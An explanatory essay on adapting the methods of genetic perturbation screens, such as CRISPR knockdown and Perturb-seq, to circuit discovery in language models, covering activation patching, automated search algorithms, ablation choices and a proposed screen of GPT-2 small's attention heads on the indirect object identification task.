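# Using the methods of genetic perturbation screens to find circuits in neural networks

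## What a genetic screen and a circuit search each measure

In a genetic perturbation screen, biologists disable many genes, usually one per cell, and record what changes to infer what each gene does and which genes regulate which. Circuit discovery applies a similar procedure to artificial neural networks. Researchers replace the output of one internal part of a trained network, measure how the network's behaviour changes, and infer which parts produce that behaviour. Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned.

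Genetic screens and circuit searches both study a mechanism by breaking parts of it, and they are prone to similar errors. A part may look unimportant because another part compensates for its loss, or look important only because of how the experimenter broke it. Geneticists have developed controls, pooled designs and statistical tests to guard against these errors, but circuit researchers regularly use few of them. Whether these methods would work on neural networks depends on what each kind of experiment measures.

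### Genes, guides and knockdown

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA. For most of the genes in these experiments, the RNA then serves as the instructions for a protein. A gene's expression is the amount of its RNA in the cell. Genes regulate one another, for instance when the protein from one gene attaches to the DNA near another and raises or lowers its expression. *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* (Tejada-Lapuerta, Bertin and colleagues, 2025) describes the gene regulatory network as the graph of these influences, and says its links should reflect cascades of biochemical events rather than just correlations. If the expression of genes A and B rises and falls together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or some other gene may drive both. Disabling A and then measuring B's expression helps distinguish these possibilities.

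The usual tool for disabling a gene is CRISPR. It consists of a protein, most often the DNA-cutting enzyme Cas9, and a guide, an RNA molecule that brings the protein to the target gene by matching about 20 letters of its DNA. The cell tends to insert or delete a few letters when it repairs the cut. Since cells read genes three letters at a time, the change usually garbles the rest of the gene and cuts short the protein it encodes. *Dissecting conserved molecular mechanisms of biological toxin activity through CRISPR screening* (2026) describes this as the standard way to make a knockout. For a knockdown, biologists use CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), in which a form of Cas9 that can no longer cut is fused to a protein that represses expression. The DNA stays intact, but the cell makes less RNA from the gene.

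A pooled screen perturbs thousands of genes in one dish. Biologists synthesise a library of guides, load it into a virus and infect a large population of cells, so that each cell picks up a guide more or less at random. In the older kind of screen, they then apply a pressure such as a drug and sequence the guides in the surviving cells. *Perturbomics* describes this procedure. It produces one number per gene, and a guide that has become rare points to a gene the cells needed.

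### One Perturb-seq experiment

Perturb-seq also uses a pool of guides, but it measures an RNA profile instead of a single number. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, ran the first genome-scale screen of this kind. Their main experiment targeted all 9,866 genes expressed in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. Each element of the library held two guides against the same gene. A virus carried the library into cells that already made the CRISPRi protein, and eight days later the team isolated single cells in droplets and sequenced their RNA. The sequencing identified the guides in each cell and counted the cell's RNA from each gene.

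They discarded cells with guides targeting more than one gene. This left more than 2.5 million cells across three screens, two in K562 cells and one in a retinal cell line, with a median of over 100 cells per perturbation. The profile includes the target gene's RNA, so they could also check that each perturbation had worked. The median knockdown in K562 cells was 85.5%.

An effect in this experiment is a difference in expression between cells with a perturbed gene and control cells, which carried non-targeting guides that match no gene. The team expressed every measurement relative to the control cells, then averaged over the cells that shared a perturbation. This produced the table of effects, which has one row per perturbed gene and one column per measured gene, with a change in expression in each entry. When the team compared whole profiles with those of control cells, 2,987 of 9,608 perturbations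 (31.1%) had a detectable effect, compared with 11 of 585 controls (1.9%).

The rows are more useful than a survival count, because a simple readout groups together genes that act by different mechanisms. Replogle and colleagues looked for similar rows and found that the row for *C7orf26*, a gene of unknown function, resembled those for *INTS10*, *INTS13* and *INTS14*, which encode parts of a known protein complex called Integrator. Biochemical experiments then showed that the four proteins form a stable unit. Luo Lab's *A Tale of Two Subunits—and 1,945 More Suspects* describes a March 2026 preprint in which Shi and colleagues extended the method to the whole mouse brain, perturbing 1,947 disease-related genes and profiling 7.7 million cells.

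Every entry in such a table is a total effect. Knocking down gene A may change gene B directly or through a chain of other genes, and the entry does not show which.

### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

The example network throughout this comparison with genetics is GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards but remains a common test case because people have studied it closely. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

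GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Twelve layers then modify it in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions: it weighs the current and earlier positions, reads mostly from those with high weight, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP layer transforms each position separately. Neither overwrites anything. If xᵢ is the residual stream on entering layer i, and hᵢⱼ is the function that head j computes, the stream after the heads is

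xᵢ + hᵢ,₀(xᵢ) + hᵢ,₁(xᵢ) + … + hᵢ,₁₁(xᵢ).

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the input to any component is the sum of all earlier outputs, and there is a possible edge from each component to every later one. The model has 144 heads, which researchers label by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose a behaviour of GPT-2 small that is simple enough to analyse in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that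 of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the prompts the model gets wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, lower presumably because the right name must have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

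### One activation patching experiment

To see what a single head contributes, researchers compare a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupt IOI sentences by changing the second "John" to another name, such as "Sally". No name is then repeated, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely and the logit difference between them falls to roughly zero.

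An experiment on head 9.9 then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 9.9.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes with the wrong value in place.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 2 from that in step 3.
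5. Average over many prompt pairs, then repeat for the other 143 heads.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupted prompt and 2.4 in the patched run. The head's score is then −1.2, about a third of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. Testing every head on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 144,000 patched runs, a modest amount of computing for a model this small.

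Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction noising. The experimenter puts corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for what breaks. In denoising, the experimenter puts clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. Noising is like a knockdown in a healthy cell, and denoising is something like a rescue experiment, in which a geneticist puts a working gene back into a mutant.

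Noising tests whether a component is necessary in an otherwise intact run, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient in an otherwise corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose component C works only if it receives the right input from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one alone has no effect. The second arrangement is common enough to matter, since GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others fail.

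Patching also misses components that respond to what the two prompts share. A head that detects that a name should come at the end of the sentence gives much the same output with "Sally" as with "John", so its score will be near zero however much the model relies on it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as the measure, partly because it can reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

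### The published circuit

Patching a whole head measures its total effect, like an entry in a Perturb-seq table. Wang and colleagues also wanted to measure direct effects, so they introduced path patching, which sends a head's corrupted output to only one chosen destination and keeps the other heads along the way at their clean values. They used it to work backwards from the model's output.

Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) directly raise the logit difference. These Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Patching the paths into the Name Movers' queries, the signals that determine where a head attends, revealed four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John". These depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition: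 Duplicate Token Heads, and Induction Heads that work together with Previous Token Heads. Eight backup heads bring the total to 26 heads in seven classes.

To check the result, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search picked heads to expose a gap, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The team also left the MLP layers in place throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out.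 The 26 heads are therefore a careful human account of the mechanism with known gaps, and most automated methods have had their accuracy scored against this circuit and a few others like it.

### Automating the search

By Hanna and colleagues' count GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, far too many to explore by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote an algorithm for the pruning, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the activation on the edge with its corrupted value. It then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. If G is the full model, H the graph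 that remains so far and e the edge under test, ACDC deletes e for good whenever

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and an earlier manual study had found all 68. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and that in one case the order in which the algorithm visited the edges changed the outcome. The second problem follows from the design. ACDC tests each edge in a network from which it has already removed others, as if a geneticist tried every new knockout in a strain that carried all the previous harmless ones.

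Each of these tests needs a fresh run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the test with an estimate. One backward pass through a network yields the gradient at every activation, meaning the rate at which the final measure changes as that activation changes. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, multiplies the gradient by the distance the activation would have to travel:

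score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(clean prompt).

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of component u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a loss such as the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥ is its gradient with respect to the input of component v. Scoring every edge for a prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

EAP uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of patching, although the true effect is nonlinear. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in true patching scores. But averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC did. That result may mean little if the published circuits are incomplete, a concern Syed and colleagues also raise about their benchmark.

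The line fails worst where the curve is flat at the clean prompt and bends further along, since EAP then gives a score near zero to an edge that matters. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m blends of the corrupted and clean prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m,

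where z and z′ without subscripts are the numerical encodings of the two prompts. Five blends were enough in practice. Over six tasks the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits built on real patching scores sometimes beat both.

### How the two experiments correspond

| Genetic screen | Circuit search | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Component: a head, an MLP layer or a learned feature | Both are things one can disable, but a head may do several unrelated jobs |
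| Guide | Replacement value: zero, an average, or an activation from another prompt | Loosely. A guide selects the target; in a network the code does that, and the value determines what the target emits instead |
| Cell | Prompt | Researchers can run one prompt under every perturbation, but can sequence a cell only once |
| Control cells | The unpatched run | Control cells are other cells; the unpatched run uses the very same prompt |
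| Expression profile | The output, or the activations of later components | Most circuit searches keep a single number from the output |
| Gene regulatory network | Circuit | The possible edges of a circuit are known in advance |

A search that records only the logit difference is closer to the older survival screens than to Perturb-seq, which records an expression profile for each perturbation. Like those older screens, it can fail to distinguish components with different functions. For example, disabling either a Name Mover Head or an S-Inhibition Head lowers the logit difference, although the two do different things. Wang and colleagues told them apart by studying attention patterns and designing experiments for each class. A closer counterpart of Perturb-seq would ablate each of the 144 heads and record the change in every other head's output in a 144-by-144 table. Heads affect only later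 layers, so 9,504 of the 20,736 entries could differ from zero. One could then look for heads with similar rows, as Replogle and colleagues did for genes.

### Where the correspondence breaks

A network gives the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component e for one prompt pair as

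S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)),

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted prompts, M is the activation of e on the given prompt, and Y is the resulting output measure. Both terms come from the same prompt in the same model, so the score is exact. Nobody can do this with a cell. Sequencing destroys it, which leaves no way to observe one cell both with and without a perturbation, and the readings are noisy because many RNA molecules escape detection. This is why Replogle and colleagues needed a hundred cells where a circuit search needs one pair of runs.

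An exact score applies only to the prompt it was measured on. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI, the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, and the circuits built on them were unstable. Replication in a network therefore requires new prompts, since repeating a run adds no information. Replicating edge scores takes a lot of compute. Their formula of two forward passes per edge and prompt gives about 65 million passes for exact scores of 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts.

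Genetic screens and circuit searches also differ in how much of the wiring is known beforehand. A researcher studying a neural network has its code and weights, and so knows every edge along which information could travel, but not which edges a behaviour uses. In human cells, as Tejada-Lapuerta and colleagues point out, the true regulatory network is mostly unknown and depends heavily on context. It also contains feedback loops, whereas the standard causal models that biologists fit to single-cell data assume there are none. A transformer has no loops within a single forward pass, so some causal methods from genomics may suit transformers better than cells.

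The interventions also differ in precision. Path patching alters one edge and leaves the component's other connections alone, while a guide RNA acts on a whole gene and sometimes on its neighbours. About 7.5% of the perturbations in the Replogle screen also knocked down an adjacent gene. An experimenter can inspect every activation in a network, whereas Perturb-seq measures RNA but not the proteins through which much of the regulation happens.

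Circuit discovery may still have something to learn from genetics, because good access to a network does not reduce the number of possible experiments. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on how neuroscience and machine learning borrow each other's methods, cites results that fully understanding a circuit can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units. The 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. It is also unclear whether heads are the right units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts. If these points hold, the methods most worth borrowing are those for handling many targets, combinations of targets and variation between samples, while corrections for faulty measurement matter less.

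### What has crossed over so far

The earliest work connecting genetic and neural perturbation experiments predates CRISPR. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied the same analysis to five DNA-repair genes in yeast and to eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm. The analysis gives each element a Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all possible orders of adding the elements to the system. They had measurements for 21 of the 32 combinations of genes and 31 of the 256 combinations of neurons, and predicted the rest. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* later used the same approach on the neurons and connections of an artificial network.

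Pooled perturbation has also been tried in language models. In *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023) put several random perturbations into each sample and separated their effects by computation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) did much the same with attention heads and needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a head-by-head search. Both groups drew on compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, so the similarity between their methods reflects a common source as much as borrowing from genetics. Two studies from June 2026, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* and *See What I See, Know What I Think*, also use random head ablations this way, though the second uses them only to rank heads roughly. Bair and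 colleagues worked on tasks such as mathematics and code in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their result does not show whether a pooled screen would recover the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, and they say that the heads they find are necessary for a task but do not form a self-contained circuit.

ProxySPEX, a method that Bair and colleagues compare with their own, also estimates interactions between heads. Méloux and colleagues reran circuit discovery on 100 resampled datasets to see how much the resulting circuit changed.

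No published work appears to have run a complete screen on a neural network, with controls, pooled perturbations, interactions, replication and validation in a single design, so the full method is still a proposal. Circuit discovery has no agreed equivalent of the non-targeting guide. It also has no standard tool for deciding in advance how many prompts an experiment needs, whereas biologists can now plan the size of a Perturb-seq experiment with a framework such as *PerturbPlan* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026).

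## Choosing what to perturb and how

A researcher designing a screen has to choose which parts to perturb and how to perturb each one. Geneticists rarely dispute which parts to perturb, since genes are separate stretches of DNA and a large screen can cover all of them. They think mostly about how to perturb them. In a neural network, neither choice is settled, and either can change the circuit that a search finds.

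### Knockout, knockdown and activation

Knocking out a gene with Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, which is itself toxic. *Perturbomics* explains that the harm to a cell therefore depends partly on how many copies of the gene it carries. A cancer cell with many copies of an unimportant gene is cut many times, so it can seem to need that gene. The cell may also repair a cut by adding or removing a multiple of three DNA letters, which keeps the rest of the gene readable and sometimes leaves a working protein.

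Replogle and colleagues chose CRISPRi partly because it acts more evenly across cells, and partly because losing a gene's function produces a detectable change more often than boosting it does. CRISPRi knockdown is only partial, so *CRISPR Screening in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of liver cancer screens, recommends it for genes whose complete loss would kill the cell too early to measure much. The review also describes CRISPR activation (CRISPRa), in which the disabled Cas9 carries a protein that raises expression. CRISPRa suits searches for genes that restrain a tumour when they become more active.

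### What to put in place of a head's output

In a neural network, the experimenter can replace a head's output with any values, and must choose which to use. A(x) is the output of a component on prompt x, and M(x, a) is the model's output when a replaces A(x). X′ is another prompt drawn at random from the same task, π(x) is the corrupted partner of x, E is an average over prompts, and L measures how far the output has moved from the normal M(x). Most of these definitions follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

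| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)] | How much does the model need the part of the output that varies between prompts? |
| Resample ablation | A(X′) | What happens if the component responds to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)) | How much does the model need the facts that differ between two matched prompts? |
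| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the model do if the component carried no information about the prompt? |
| Partial interpolation | αA(x) + (1 − α)r, where r is any replacement above | How does the effect grow with the dose? |
| Steering | h + αv, where h is the residual stream and v a chosen direction | What happens if the stream contains more of some signal? |

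Zero ablation resembles a gene knockout, except that a cell can contain no molecules of a protein, whereas a head's output is almost never zero. Later layers were trained with the steady part of that output present, so zero may be as unusual an input to them as any other number. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which keeps the steady part, but the average may be a value the head never produces.

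Resampled values are real outputs, but they come from a different prompt and so conflict with the rest of the run. Counterfactual ablation, the activation patching described earlier, reduces this conflict by using two prompts that match word for word wherever possible. Matching prompts are easy to write for IOI but hard to write for a broad behaviour with no obvious partner prompt. Because the two prompts share most of their words, the patched value also still contains some information about x.

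### How much of an effect comes from the replacement

Li and Janson argue that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the later layers need, and only this part of the damage shows how important the component was. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The later layers then respond as they would to a different prompt, or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

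Optimal ablation tries to measure only the damage from deleting information. It replaces the output with a constant a\* that is the same for every prompt, so a\* carries no information about any particular prompt. Zero, the mean and a random resample carry none either, so all four replacements delete the same amount, and any extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. The constant a\* does the least damage because it minimizes g(a), the average loss when a constant a replaces the output. Resampling gives an expected loss equal to the average of g over many values of a, which cannot be lower than the minimum. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

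For the median attention head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 88.9% of that under counterfactual ablation. By this account, spoofing causes about two-thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect and almost nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect. Optimal and counterfactual ablation also ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation.

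The argument seems sound for one component at a time but is weaker for whole circuits. Li and Janson report large gains for circuits too. With 1,000 edges kept, the best IOI circuits had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. But a circuit test replaces many components at once, each with its own trained constant. Those constants might themselves improve the output, for instance by raising the scores of names in general, which would make the circuit look more complete than it is.

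*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested EAP with three kinds of replacement. It scored the circuits by how far their behaviour was from the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, with zero as the best score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, counterfactual values scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. This comparison favours counterfactual values, because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits. On a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the mean and optimal constants recovered the true edges slightly better than counterfactual values did (0.78 and 0.77, against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Optimal ablation therefore has no clear advantage yet for finding circuits, though there is a good case for using it to measure importance.

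### Off-target guides and unnatural activations

Spoofing is roughly analogous to the off-target effect in genetics, in which a guide also disrupts a gene other than its target. *Genome-aware annotation of CRISPR guides validates targets in variant cell lines* (Lam, Thomas and Jackson, 2024) checked 55 commercially available knockout libraries and found such guides in every one. *Multiple-gene targeting and mismatch tolerance can confound analysis* (Fortin, Tan and colleagues, 2019) traced the resulting biases in screens of 391 cancer cell lines.

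These artefacts can rank among the top hits. *Mitigation of off-target toxicity in CRISPR-Cas9 screens for essential non-coding elements* describes screens of regulatory DNA in which the guides with the largest effects were acting off target. CRISPRi and CRISPRa, which do not cut DNA, had different off-targets that were also harmful. A large ablation score in a neural network could likewise be due to off-target effects.

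The remedies differ, though. An off-target guide damages a second gene, and biologists can often predict this by comparing the guide with the genome. In the screens of regulatory DNA, filtering the CRISPRi library by a specificity score removed the misleading guides. In a neural network, a replacement value changes exactly the activation the experimenter chose. The problem is how later layers respond to it, and researchers have no equivalent of the genome to search to predict that response.

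Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that an intervention can easily produce activations that the network never produces itself. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the rim with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. They found such departures in three popular methods. A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but dangerous if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant. That pathway could even produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, and the researcher could then mistake an artefact for confirmation. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training with a penalty on unnatural activations, which they present as a first step.

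Genetic screens usually target each gene with several guides. Two guides rarely have the same off-target effects, so an effect that appears with both probably comes from the targeted gene. A circuit search could easily copy this by testing each attention head with two or three replacement values and putting more trust in effects that persist across them.

### The correct circuit can depend on the ablation

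Even without artefacts, two ablations may give different circuits because they ask different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a circuit test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to noise or denoise
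- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust" compares seven published studies, no two of which ablated in the same way. It also retests the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must choose between two names, and finds that the circuit's faithfulness of 87% depends on how the ablation is done. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, which means the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. Scores were lower when activations were replaced with those from another input instead of with their mean, and also when every token position was ablated.

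Because flaws in the IOI circuit could explain this result, Miller and colleagues turned to compiled models, for which the right answer is known. The tool Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an edge runs directly from the input to the head that does the counting, and the head uses only each token's position from that edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the edge appears to do nothing, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge appear essential.

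Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this model. The algorithms used resampling but were scored against the circuit implied by zero ablation, which includes the edge, so they appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit implied by resampling, which all three recovered perfectly. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether information about position counts as part of the task. By the same reasoning, Miller and colleagues advise using zero ablation for IOI if the circuit should include the machinery that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the aim is only to learn how the model selects the name.

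Later work has found the same sensitivity in larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by patching in activations from corrupted prompts. When it used mean ablation instead, its circuits for a Python documentation task had an accuracy of 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, though a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) adds that faithfulness under zero replacement can be higher for the worse of two circuits.

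The choice between perturbing components and perturbing edges also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Broad comparisons between tasks may hold even under a change of ablation method that would alter which components belong to any one circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models with zero ablation, then repeated the work with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

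### Doses between on and off

A knockout and a full ablation each give one point on a dose-response curve. Domingo, Minaeva and colleagues measured more of the curve for four genes in K562 cells (*Nonlinear transcriptional responses to gradual modulation of transcription factor dosage*, 2026). They used 96 guides, many placed at intervals around where transcription of the gene starts, in one cell line with CRISPRi and another with CRISPRa. Expression of the four genes ranged from 28% to 174% of normal. Many downstream genes responded nonlinearly, and the expression of some rose and then fell as the dose increased. Responses were nonlinear even within the range that gaining or losing one copy of a gene would produce, so a single strong knockdown could misrepresent the effects of ordinary variation.

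Partial interpolation is the direct counterpart. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) applies it to attention heads at eight values of α, from 0 (the knocked-out output) through 1 (normal) to 3 (amplified). Plotting the effect against α also helps check gradient methods. For example, suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.4, but the difference is still 3.6 at α = 0.75 and 3.5 at α = 0.5 (both values are invented). Almost all the drop then happens below α = 0.5, so EAP would miss the head because it takes its gradient at α = 1.

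*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses partial ablations as a stricter test. It divides a model's weights into components and requires the output to stay the same when the unimportant ones are ablated by any amount, in any combination. Testing every combination is impossible, so the method samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

Steering is closer to CRISPRa. The direction v is often the average activation on prompts that express some concept minus the average on prompts that don't. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that, as the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. They confirmed the pattern in eleven language models. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026)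 reports three different dose-response curves across five behavioural traits. For two of the traits, steering did nothing at any strength except suppress the model's usual behaviour. Testing only one strength can therefore overstate or understate what a direction does. Even a clear effect shows only what adding more of the signal can do, and the model may not rely on that signal for the behaviour under study.

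### Heads, edges, neurons and features

Large units are easy to test but hard to interpret. In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But these circuits were hardly specific, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific, and ablating them damaged mainly their own task, but their median overlap with the whole-task circuit was only 3.9%. Most of the components that tasks shared were MLP layers, so a screen of heads alone may be more specific.

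Perturbing edges is a middle course between perturbing whole heads and splitting them up, and it shows which of a head's connections matter. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, EAP's edge circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.03, while circuits of whole components found by the matching method scored 0.38 (lower is better). Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts all of a component's outgoing edges as part of the circuit.

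Sparse features are meant to be better units than those the architecture supplies. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The evidence for these features is mixed. Mueller and colleagues found that they were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model computes. Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that circuits of features also fail to be both consistent and specific.

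### What a search of labelled parts misses

Researchers faced with thousands of features may also be tempted to study only the ones they can already name. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested what this misses in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the expression profiles of about 100 million cells, with genes as tokens. An earlier study had traced 30 features per layer, picked from those with the best biological labels. Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 active features at layer 5.

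The experiment set each feature to zero in 20 K562 cells and measured the change in every feature at three later layers. It kept an effect as an edge if the shift exceeded half a standard deviation and was consistent. These edges represent total effects, not direct ones. The run took 17.7 hours on a laptop and produced 1,393,850 edges, compared with 52,116 from the 30 labelled features. The increase came from tracing more features. The average number of edges per feature fell from 1,737 to 343, but this run also used fewer cells and measured a quarter as many later layers.

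The result for the hubs, the features with the most edges, is more informative. Eight of the top 20 had no biological annotation, so a search restricted to labelled features would have missed them. The other 12 had labels, and that 60% is slightly above the 53.8% rate among all features, although Kendiukhov presents the hubs as a sharp contrast with that rate. Whether a feature has a label is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a hub.

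Kendiukhov compares this with study bias in databases of gene interactions. Biologists run more experiments on well-known genes, so the databases list more interactions for them. Those genes then look central, which leads biologists to study them further. An unstudied gene has few listed interactions whether or not it is important. The labels on Geneformer's features have the same bias because they come from databases of gene function, so a feature that tracks little-studied genes is likely to have no label. Screening every gene or feature avoids choosing targets by how much is already known about them. Replogle and colleagues could assign a function to *C7orf26* only because their screen included genes of unknown function.

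Circuit research has its own version of the cycle in benchmarks that treat the 26 published IOI heads as the truth.

### A design for the IOI task

For IOI, the natural first screen covers all 144 attention heads, whether or not they have a published role. There are few enough to test every one, and the results can be compared with the known circuit. The 32,491 edges can be tested later, once the screen has shown which heads to examine more closely, and sparse features can be tested once a head seems to have several functions. The screen leaves the MLP layers intact, as the original study did, so its results apply only to the heads' part of the mechanism.

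Counterfactual ablation is the best main perturbation here. It isolates how the model picks the right name, matched prompts are easy to write, and its effects came closest to those of optimal ablation in Li and Janson's comparison. Their loss covers the whole output, however, so the ratios between the methods' effects may differ for the logit difference. Optimal ablation is practical for single heads, but not for experiments that remove many combinations of heads, because the best constants change with the combination. A sensible plan would be to repeat the single-head screen with mean and optimal ablation, treat disagreements as possible spoofing, and measure a dose curve for each head that matters.

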